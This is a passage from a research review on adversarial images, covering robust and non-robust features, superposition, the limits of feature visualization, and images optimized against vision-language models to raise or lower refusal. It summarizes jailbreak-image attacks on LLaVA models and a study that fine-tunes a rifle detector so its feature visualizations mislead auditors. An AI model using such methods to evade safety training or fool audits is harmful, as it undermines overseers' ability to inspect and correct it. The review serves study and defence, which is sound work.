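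Two further results suggest that the difference is real rather than an arbitrary cut-off. Crawford and colleagues applied the small crops, rotations, flips and colour changes they had used in training to the adversarial images. About 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong class. Only 4% of the images made with Nakkiran's method did, and 86% returned to the correct class. The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to change the features that the networks shared stayed at about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13/255.

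The score depends on the assumption that networks trained on the same data learn the same features. If one network learned a real regularity that the other four did not, the score would count it as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

### Grain that belongs to something recognizable

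Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognizable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture is not recognizable on its own, and a small perturbation can imitate it, but it appears in photographs because dogs appear in them. The alternative is that the features respond to artefacts of the dataset, which have no connection with any visible object.

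To decide between these, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on the two kinds of relabelled data and tested them on images rebuilt from the activations of a robust classifier. If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, they would be missing from the rebuilt images. The classifier trained with random labels would then score at chance, and the one trained with systematically wrong labels would score below chance.

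On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the first classifier got 21% to 23% right, depending on how robust the source of the rebuilt images was, and the second got 11% to 14%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the first got 24% to 31% and the second got 22% to 24%. The second classifier's results are more convincing because leakage cannot explain them, although on CIFAR-10 they are only 1 to 4 points above guessing.

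The argument also holds only if the rebuilt images are free of unrelated artefacts, and they may not be. Crawford and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a robust dataset was right only 2.0% of the time under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks on it used features that other networks shared, so Crawford and colleagues concluded that the robust dataset still contained non-robust features. They explained this much as Springer and colleagues would, by proposing that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so nobody can filter out one kind and keep the other. But some leftover artefacts could equally have raised the scores in the earlier test. Entanglement between the two kinds of features is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the grain it accounts for.

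### Useful for what?

All these experiments use classifiers trained on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in another way. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

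The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, even though the non-robust version worked well for ordinary classification. The non-robust features that Li and colleagues extracted from the networks trained without labels did not carry over to other methods either. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of training.

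This conflicts more with the 2019 paper's title than with its claim. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with a label, and a pattern can predict a label without helping a network fill in missing patches. Li and colleagues add that the regularities a network uses depend on its training objective as well as its images.

Li and colleagues tested four training methods, which did not include CLIP's training on captions or a language model's training on text. The 43.7% for CIFAR-10 classifiers is therefore only indirect evidence that a perturbation that works on a VLM uses real regularities in its training data.

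### Many features in few dimensions

An account from research on the inner workings of networks puts the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. For an activation vector h, which is the sum of feature directions v_i (each of length 1) multiplied by their strengths a_i, the reading for feature j is

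v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The second term is interference. It stays small in ordinary images because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large. If a hundred unrelated features each overlap with the "skull" direction by 0.1, an ordinary image that fully activates one of them adds 0.1 to the skull reading, which the network can learn to ignore. A perturbation that raises each of the hundred by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real skull would.

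The arithmetic resembles that of the hundred weak features, each of which was real evidence about the label. In this case, though, none of the hundred has anything to do with skulls, and they matter only because of where the network happened to put them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of very small networks closely followed the number of features they packed into each dimension, but its authors were hesitant about how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks, interference was about twice as high in the non-robust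 one.

In a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the model more robust reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition there directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations as a combination of a few features. It reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, which is indirect evidence that they have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, adversarial images activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images. This is what one would expect if an attack works by adding up many small overlaps between features.

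Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial perturbations in a small artificial network with known feature directions. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between those directions and compared it with the attack an optimization program found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they gave every class its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

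Stevinson and colleagues then made real image classifiers represent their ten classes in a layer with few dimensions. In one case, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships, as expected from the overlaps between classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, even though attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability, and the researchers say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain some of the rest.

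Superposition also has to explain why a network can learn from mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. A new network could learn from these combinations if it packed its features in a similar way, and Stevinson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the same data from different starting weights develop similar overlaps. But Gorton and Lewis did not test their theoretical argument on the relabelled datasets. For now, the non-robust features account explains the results on those datasets more directly.

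### What this means for refusal

A photograph of a dog shows a dog whether or not anyone trains a model on it. No photograph comes with a correct answer to the question of whether a model should refuse. The definition of a useful feature therefore needs a different label, and the natural choice is what safety training rewarded:

E[r · f(x, p)] ≥ ρ

Here x is the image, p is the accompanying request, and r is +1 if training rewarded a refusal and −1 if it rewarded an answer. The average is over the examples the developers chose. A feature can be useful in this sense without being a sign of harm. If most of the harmful examples contained screenshots and most of the harmless ones contained photographs, the sharp edges of on-screen text would predict refusal. If the developers used only text in safety training, no image feature could have predicted refusal there. An image could then change whether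 the model refuses only by producing activations like those that words produce.

The accounts make different predictions about the photograph of a loaf that makes a model refuse to give baking advice. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about refusal too, the perturbation contains patterns that went with refusal in safety training, however grainy they look. A researcher could test this by adapting the relabelling experiment. They would perturb many harmless photographs in this way, train a second model to refuse the requests that come with them, and then give it unaltered images with requests that the first model refuses. If the second model refuses those requests more often than it did before this training, the perturbations contained something that safety training had taught the first model. The researcher would also need to check that the second model had not learned to refuse everything.

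If Springer and colleagues are right, even the grain on the loaf may come from something recognizable, such as the texture of old bone. The same attack on a model with a robust encoder might then produce an image of the whole skull.

If the perturbation exploits a bug in the model, slightly cropping or rotating the image should be enough to make the model give baking advice again. A second copy of the model, trained the same way from different starting weights, should give the advice even when the image is left intact. We would then learn nothing about safety training from the pattern, whatever people saw in it.

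Because of superposition, a skull that appears on the loaf could push the model towards refusal only because the skull direction happens to overlap with the refusal direction, even if safety training never involved skulls. In that case, an ordinary photograph of a skull would have little effect, and small amounts of many unrelated things, such as fabric or lettering, might have the same effect as the skull on the loaf.

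A recognizable pattern does not settle whether an attack exploits a flaw of the model or a real regularity in its data. People are most likely to recognize something when the model is robust and the perturbation budget is large. Yet at a budget of 16/255, about a quarter of the successful attacks on the robust network that Crawford and colleagues tested were still likely bugs. Their score also does not account for how the images look to people.

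## If a person recognizes something in an optimized image, is the model using it?

A person can recognize something in an optimized image that plays no part in the model's response. The optimization method may favour smooth, object-like shapes, or the viewer may be guessing from a colour and a curve. Most of what researchers know about this comes from feature visualization, which optimizes an image to strongly activate a chosen part of a network. Researchers use these images to infer what that part responds to, much as someone might use a skull that appears on a loaf in an optimized image to infer what makes a model refuse.

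### How feature visualization works

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the standard method in *Feature Visualization*. A researcher first chooses an objective, which is a number f(x) that the network computes from an image x. It might be the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places), or the score for a class such as "dog". It can also measure how far the activations g(x) of a layer point in some direction v:

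f(x) = v · g(x)

The program starts from random noise and moves the image up the gradient in small steps of size η:

x ← x + η ∇ₓf(x)

What appears in an optimized image depends partly on the objective. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a program that maximizes the probability of "dog" can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better pictures when they maximized the score itself. Similarly, an image optimized to make a refusal probable might contain no sign of harm and only make the usual ways of starting an answer less likely.

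Optimizing an image for the objective alone produces fine, repetitive noise, which Olah and colleagues considered closely related to adversarial examples. They could not fully explain the noise, but they traced part of it to layers that sample the image at intervals, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add an image prior. Some priors penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which reduces the noise but also softens real edges. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest priors restrict the search to images that a trained image generator can produce. These give the most realistic images, but Olah and colleagues warned that it can be hard to tell which parts came from the model being studied and which from the prior.

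Even when the content comes from the network, one picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to. The picture for one channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah and colleagues changed the objective to produce a varied set of pictures, some had no eyes. The channel responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. If a single optimized image shows a skull, the part of the model responsible for it might respond to bone texture, or to skulls and several unrelated things.

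### Legibility that comes from the prior

Ordinary CLIP usually gives static when a program optimizes an image to match a phrase. Fort and Whitaker (2025) showed in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that the right prior is enough to change this, without any change to CLIP. They wrote the image I as a sum of components at many resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Each P_r is an r by r grid of colour values, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and "resize" stretches it to the full image size of 224 by 224. The tanh function keeps the result within the range of valid colours. The program adjusts all the grids at once to make CLIP's output for the image more similar to its output for a description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

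Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the procedure. When they optimized the pixels directly, they got noise. When they averaged over randomly altered copies of the image and over three CLIP models, some structure appeared, but it was not coherent. When they also used the multi-resolution sum, they got natural-looking pictures of the scene described.

An example shows why the sum has this effect. Suppose that over a patch of 100 pixels, the gradient is a faint overall brightening of 0.1 plus grain that alternates between +1 and −1. A program that adjusts each pixel separately adds ten times as much grain as brightening. If the image also includes a coarse component, a single number that brightens all 100 pixels together, that component's gradient is the sum of the pixels' gradients. The grain cancels in this sum, and the brightening adds up to 100 × 0.1 = 10. After one step, the patch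 has brightened by 10.1 units while the grain is still 1, so the same gradient now produces a broad patch of light instead of static.

The prior changes only the path of the search, and the model scores every image exactly as it did before. In Fort and Whitaker's account, the images that match a description include both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns, and the prior steers the search towards the pictures. A rule about resolutions contains no information about volcanoes, so the volcano shows that CLIP has learned something about what volcanoes look like. But it does not show that a high score for "volcano" on some other image depends on anything a person would call a volcano, since static can get a high score too. If the prior is a trained image generator, the volcano's appearance might come from the generator instead of CLIP.

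A failure to get a legible picture is also weak evidence. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason. They also found that CLIP tended to spell out the content of the description in the picture, which is relevant to images that contain writing. To stop this, they had to penalize similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

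A useful control for the loaf with the skull would be to run the same program, with the same prior and photograph, towards an unrelated goal, such as making the model mention the weather. If viewers still see a skull, the skull came from the original photograph or the prior.

### Legible gradients without much robustness

Earlier work on robust classifiers suggested another reason to trust a legible image. If only robust models have legible gradients, a legible image would be a sign that the model responds little to static. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan seemed to strengthen this link with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which built the multi-resolution idea into a classifier. The classifier receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Without adversarial training, they reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on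 CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. Images optimized against the model also showed recognizable objects of the target class.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. With the released code and the same standard attacks, they got 62% and 48%. With attacks designed for this classifier, accuracy fell to 11% and 14%. The randomness in the classifier, and its way of combining predictions, had made the gradients a poor guide to nearby adversarial images, so the standard attacks had missed many that existed. (An error in the first version of their report had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the error, and these figures come from the corrected version.)

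People can still recognize things in the model's gradients. Some of the perturbations that fooled the model look like the new class, as when a cat turns into a dog, while others don't look like anything in particular. Ganz and colleagues found that training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients makes it more robust, but recognizable gradients don't reliably show that a model is robust. Even when an optimized image contains a clear skull, the model may be changing its answer because of noise in the same image.

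### Networks that give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that an optimized image can be unrelated to what a unit in a network responds to in photographs. They took a trained image classifier with one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts, and added a small circuit with a new unit, A. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from an optimization program. A copies the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for optimized images. Feature visualization of A therefore produces a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network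 produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks, which have no such deliberately built circuit, also process optimized images differently from photographs. They took an unmodified classifier and made a visualization for each last-layer unit, where each unit stands for a known class. Then they compared the activations that the visualizations and photographs produced in every earlier layer. A score of 1 means that a "cat" visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The scores were roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The differences in the earliest layers may not matter, because those layers respond to edges and textures, but the scores were also low in layers that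 researchers describe as detecting parts of objects.

This result covers one network and one visualization method, so other models may process optimized images differently. A researcher could repeat the comparison on a VLM's vision encoder, using the loaf with the skull, several photographs of real skulls and several photographs of other things. At each layer, they would check whether the activations for the loaf are closer to those for the real skulls than to those for the other things. If they are not, that would be good evidence that the model does not represent a skull when it sees the loaf. Closer activations would not prove that it does, and Geirhos and colleagues note the same limit in their own check.

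They also proved that no refinement of the method can make such pictures reliable in general. A visualization approximates the image where f is highest, and sometimes the one where it is lowest. Suppose that a researcher knows both of these images and the values f_max and f_min. To predict the response to a new image, the researcher can always guess the midpoint, and will be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

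Geirhos and colleagues showed that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two imaginary units have identical visualizations because both give 1 for a certain picture of a skull and 0 for a blank image. But the first unit also gives 0.9 for any photograph that contains bone, while the second gives almost 0 for every photograph.

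The theorem is about worst cases. It rules out a guarantee that the pictures are informative, but leaves open whether they usually are for the networks people train. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to come up with hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues later showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2025) that the deception needs no added circuit. They fine-tuned existing networks so that the search from random noise led to an image of their choice, while responses to photographs stayed nearly the same. In one case, they used a CLIP model in a weapon detector deliberately trained to label assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, visualizing the model's "assault rifle" feature produced a recognizable rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the fault. Afterwards it produced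 a penguin, although the feature still perfectly separated photographs of rifles from others.

Testing the feature on photographs exposed the trick. None of the 100 test photographs that activated the manipulated feature most strongly showed a penguin, and most were the same ones as before the manipulation. An optimized image depends on how a model responds to inputs unlike any photograph. Training can change those responses without much effect on what the model does in ordinary use, even when, as in refusal training, nobody is trying to plant a false picture.

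### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how informative optimized pictures are for an ordinary network, rather than one built to mislead. They showed ten people pictures that strongly or weakly activated part of a classifier, then two new photographs, and asked which photograph would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and others. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimized picture and 73% for a photograph.

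So the optimized pictures contain information, but less than photographs do. But this test may understate their value. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone might not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, while an optimized picture might show only the eyes.

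Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this supposed advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering a different part in each copy. They showed 323 people, recruited online, one type of reference image or none, and asked them which copy would activate the unit more.

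| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture | 66–67% |

Optimized pictures helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The two lead researchers got similar results when they took the test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared many vision models in experiments with people and found that neither bigger models nor bigger datasets made single units easier to interpret.

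These experiments concern single units inside classifiers, and refusal may depend on something easier or harder to show in an image. But they suggest that someone who has seen one optimized image, and no photographs, will often be wrong about what a network responds to.

### Checking a reading with real objects

A recognizable pattern can still suggest good hypotheses if there is a way to test them. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They changed the internal values of an image generator, rather than individual pixels, so that the resulting images would contain things a person could describe. They optimized small patches to make a classifier label any photograph of a bee as a fly when a patch was inserted into it. The patches showed coloured circles.

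The generator was a strong prior, so it could have supplied the meaningful-looking circles even if a less visible texture changed the classifier's output. To test whether the patches worked because of what people could see in them or because of hidden patterns, Casper and colleagues looked for a real object with coloured circles and chose a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". An ordinary photograph contains no optimized texture, so the visible content must have been enough.

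Pasting arbitrary things into a photograph rarely has such an effect. When the researchers chose target classes at random and pasted in photographs of the target class itself, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%.

Still, their success rate is hard to judge, because they allowed up to ten natural objects for most of the attacks and show only the best six of 50 photographs. They describe the test as a proof of concept. The test can also confirm a reading of the image but not refute one. If the traffic light had failed, the circles might still have mattered in some form that a traffic light does not reproduce.

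The patches depended on the photographs they were made for, so those that made the model classify bees as flies looked different from those that made it classify traffic lights as flies. Casper and colleagues also tried a method based on feature visualization to make the model classify Indian elephants as African ones, but it produced no useful ideas for what to paste. Ordinary feature visualization has no source photograph, so it cannot show which additions matter only in a certain context. The skull might therefore affect the model only when it appears with bread, and a researcher should paste a photograph of a skull onto the loaf before trying other backgrounds.

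### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP provides some of the best evidence that a network can represent the same content as a person. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined individual neurons in one version of CLIP, using feature visualization and the photographs that activated each neuron most. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Few simple textures would link these images, so the neuron must respond to something closer to an idea.

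The researchers also tested how such neurons affect classification. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. When the researchers put dollar signs on a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. Handwritten words on real objects often caused misclassifications too. This is stronger evidence than a picture alone, because the researchers identified what the neuron responds to and then used that to predict a mistake that anyone could produce with a pen.

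*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that a language model first trained only on text had neurons that respond to particular content in images. Changing the activity of these neurons could remove the corresponding concept from the model's captions.

If a VLM has such neurons, a picture of a skull and the word "skull" may activate them in much the same way. An image optimized to raise that activation could therefore contain the object, the word or a mixture of both. This fits Fort and Whitaker's CLIP pictures, which tend to contain written descriptions.

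A model can represent a concept without having a recognizable neuron for it. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, yet OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or an obvious combination of neurons such as "California" and "city". They think CLIP encodes the information in a less simple form.

### What people agree on

Whether people agree on what a pattern shows is easier to test, and the dispute between Zhou and Firestone and Dujmović and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the test. In Zhou and Firestone's test with 48 labels, two correct answers out of 48 were enough for a participant to count as agreeing with the machine, and half of the people with one correct answer counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this measure 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. They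 recalculated the average agreement in the rest of Zhou and Firestone's experiments:

| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | The machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
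| Photographs with a small altered area | The machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | The machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

All of these figures are above chance, including the one for static, so people pick up something that the machine also uses. But a few images account for much of the agreement. In the test with 48 labels, people easily recognized a chain-link fence because the pattern looked like one, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images.

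Agreement also varied between images of the same class. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues picked the most and least representative of five patterns that the same method had produced. Choosing from four labels, people agreed with the machine well above chance on the most representative patterns and significantly below chance on the least representative, although both sets had fooled the machine. If a researcher optimizes an image five times and publishes only the one that looks most like a skull, readers will overestimate how recognizable the results are. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new images to fool classifiers trained on ImageNet, and people agreed with the machine on these at chance level.

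A forced choice can also detect influences too weak for anyone to name an object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that changes designed to mislead networks can also affect people's perception, even though a viewer might dismiss them as flaws in the image. So people who choose "skull" over "owl" slightly more often than chance may be responding to a faint influence without seeing a skull.

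*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes attacks on a robust classifier that also mislead people. In such cases, the person and the model may be responding to the same change, and it is questionable to call the model's answer a mistake. But agreement on these images alone does not show that they would agree on other images.

Metamers offer a way to look for disagreement between people and models. *MAME*, a 2026 paper on exploring metamers with human feedback, describes them as stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. A researcher can make a metamer for a model by searching for an image that produces the same activations as a photograph. If the model represented only what people see, that image should look like the photograph. Croce and colleagues ran a similar search on CLIP encoders, and the ordinary encoder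 gave noise. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* and concluded that networks and biological vision ignore different things.

### Text that people can read and models miss

Metamers expose content that models respond to and people cannot see. People can also see content that models do not respond to, even when it is writing, which current VLMs usually read well. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrates this with 300 images in which two texts of the same length occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other. In the example that gave the paper its title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

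Ten people typed whatever they could read, and at 512 by 512 pixels they got both the outlined and the shaded text completely right in 96.0% of the images. The researchers then tested six commercial VLMs from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked only to transcribe all the text, the models read the outlined text correctly in 80.3% to 98.7% of images and never read the shaded text. Even when told that there were two texts and how to separate them, no model read the shaded text in more than 1% of images. Some models then returned a second text more often, but it was usually made up and unrelated to the shading.

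Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The outlines disappeared, so neither people nor models could read them, but the models now read the shaded text in 93.7% to 100% of images, about as well as people. The models can therefore recognize letters made of soft shading, but sharp outlines in the same place seem to take priority. The experiment used one font style and only two image sizes. The researchers also did not test either layer alone at full size, which would have shown more directly whether the outlines cause the failure.

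Shaded text might influence a model's answer even if the model cannot transcribe it. In some cases, the models got a few letters right and filled in the rest, so part of the signal had reached them.

Many optimized images combine soft shapes that people notice with fine grain that they ignore. A person may see a skull in the shading of the loaf while the model responds mostly to the grain. Shrinking the picture would help separate the two by removing the grain and leaving the skull. If the model still refuses to give baking advice, the coarse shapes are enough to cause the refusal. If it gives the advice, the grain probably mattered, although the model might need more detail to recognize a skull.

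## What do images optimized against vision-language models actually look like?

An image optimized against a vision-language model can look like grainy noise, an object or writing. What it shows about refusal depends on what the researcher optimized it to do.

### Three aims

Researchers optimize images against VLMs to force a particular output, to make refusal less likely, or to make it more likely. Forcing an output is the targeted attack already described, with a chosen sentence as the target. Let R(x, p) be the probability that the model refuses request p accompanied by image x. A jailbreak image lowers R, and the loaf with the skull raises it.

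Suppose a skull appears in one image of each kind. If the image was optimized to make the model write "This is a skull", the skull is there because the sentence mentions one and has nothing to do with refusal. If the image raises refusal, the skull may be something that triggers it. If the image lowers refusal, the skull is unlikely to be a reason to refuse. It might make the request look harmless, as a plastic skull would in a question about Halloween, or it might cover the part of the photograph that would have triggered refusal. A viewer who looks only for new shapes would miss what was covered.

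An image that forces a model to write something harmful also stops it from refusing, but any words visible in the image may only be the ones the researcher wanted the model to write. Wang and colleagues saw writing in images they had optimized to force an output.

### Two stages of robust training

Earlier robust versions of CLIP, such as TeCoA and FARE, came from briefly training the finished encoder on perturbed ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new CLIP model on perturbed images from the start, using a much larger collection from the web. If u_i is the vector for image i and v_j the vector for caption j in the same training batch, the probability that CLIP gives to caption j is

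P(j | i) = exp(cos(u_i, v_j) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(u_i, v_k) / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the model prefers the closest caption. In the first stage, a program perturbed each image to make the wrong captions more probable, and training adjusted the image encoder to pick the right one anyway. The encoder processed almost 5.8 billion samples in this way, most of them with a budget of 4/255 and the last 128 million with 8/255. It then classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.6% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack at 4/255 it still got 60.0% right, while ordinary CLIP got none right and the best earlier robust version got 42.5%.

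In the second stage, Wang and colleagues connected this encoder to a language model to make a LLaVA model. They perturbed each training image to make the model predict the wrong next token of an answer, then trained the model to predict the right one. They limited the perturbations to 4/255 in one version and 8/255 in another.

The second stage works only after the first. When Wang and colleagues tried the second stage with ordinary CLIP, the resulting model was useless. Malik and colleagues had the same problem in 2026 when they adversarially trained a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP. They measured its captions with CIDEr, a score that is higher when a caption resembles those that people wrote for the same image. The training cut the model's average score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was still zero.

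### Writing in the pixels

Wang and colleagues tried to make the models produce six sentences, including an insult, a claim that vaccines are dangerous and the false alarm about a stock market crash. They used ten photographs per sentence and checked the outputs by eye. At 4/255, all 60 attempts succeeded on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and none succeeded on any robust model. The table gives the results at 16/255, along with caption scores under attack and accuracy on questions about text in unaltered photographs.

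| Model | Forced output, 16/255 | Caption score, 4/255 | Caption score, 16/255 | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 46.1% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 26.7% | 65.2 | 21.9 | 20.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.0% | 80.4 | 8.0 | 27.1% |
| First stage only | 55.0% | 121.1 | 18.3 | 45.1% |
| Both stages, trained at 4/255 | 20.0% | 113.3 | 41.2 | 44.5% |
| Both stages, trained at 8/255 | 3.3% | 107.8 | 37.0 | 38.9% |

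TeCoA is worse than the success rates alone suggest. Its captions were already poor at 4/255, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it tends to ignore the image when it answers, which makes it hard to steer with an adversarial image.

The apparent fragments of writing appeared in images optimized at 16/255 to elicit the stock market sentence from the models that had gone through both stages. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe this as typographic attacks emerging naturally. A typographic attack misleads a model with written words, which a person normally has to add. Here, a program produced the apparent writing while only adjusting pixels to make the sentence more probable.

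A perturbation can change the contrast between a letter and its background by twice the per-pixel budget, because it can brighten the letter's strokes and darken their surroundings. At 16/255, the contrast can change by 32 levels, or 12.5% of the brightness range. At 4/255, it can change by only 8 levels, or about 3%.

Wang and colleagues compare their observation to a finding about classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That paper attacked its most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and estimated, from a small study with human viewers, that about 10% of the resulting images no longer fitted their original labels. An attack on a robust classifier can make the picture look like a different kind of object because the classifier's output is a class. Since a VLM outputs text, one way to make it produce a particular sentence may be to put the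 words of that sentence in the image.

This limits what we can learn about refusal from the writing, because the words spell out the output the researchers wanted. No refusal depends on the concept "sell your stocks". If a researcher instead optimized the photograph of the loaf to make the model write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the word "sorry" might appear in the crust. That would show us how the model phrases its refusals, but not what makes it refuse.

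The attacks also mostly failed on the models where the writing appeared, succeeding in 12 of 60 attempts on one version and 2 of 60 on the other. For the stock market sentence, the one shown in the published pictures, they succeeded in three of ten attempts on the first version and none on the second. They succeeded every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, for which Wang and colleagues report no writing, so a legible pattern may control a model's output less than an illegible one does.

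### Jailbreak images and robust encoders

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used images meant to get around a model's safety training, which forcing a sentence about stocks does not test. They built LLaVA models on large encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially, and gave the models jailbreak images along with about 1,200 prompts that tend to produce abusive text. They counted the toxic replies with an automatic classifier.

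| Vision encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Largest robust encoder | 139 | 137 | 231 |

With the largest robust encoder, the number of toxic replies fell from 503 to 137 at a budget of 64/255. (The main text of *Robust-LLaVA* gives the budget for these figures as 128/255, but the detailed results in its appendix give 64/255.) At 128/255, the model with FARE, whose robust training was less thorough, gave more toxic replies than the one with ordinary CLIP.

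These budgets are very large. At 64/255, each colour value can change by up to a quarter of its range, and at 128/255 by up to half, which leaves plenty of room for a visible picture. But the experiment measured what the models wrote, not what people could see in the images.

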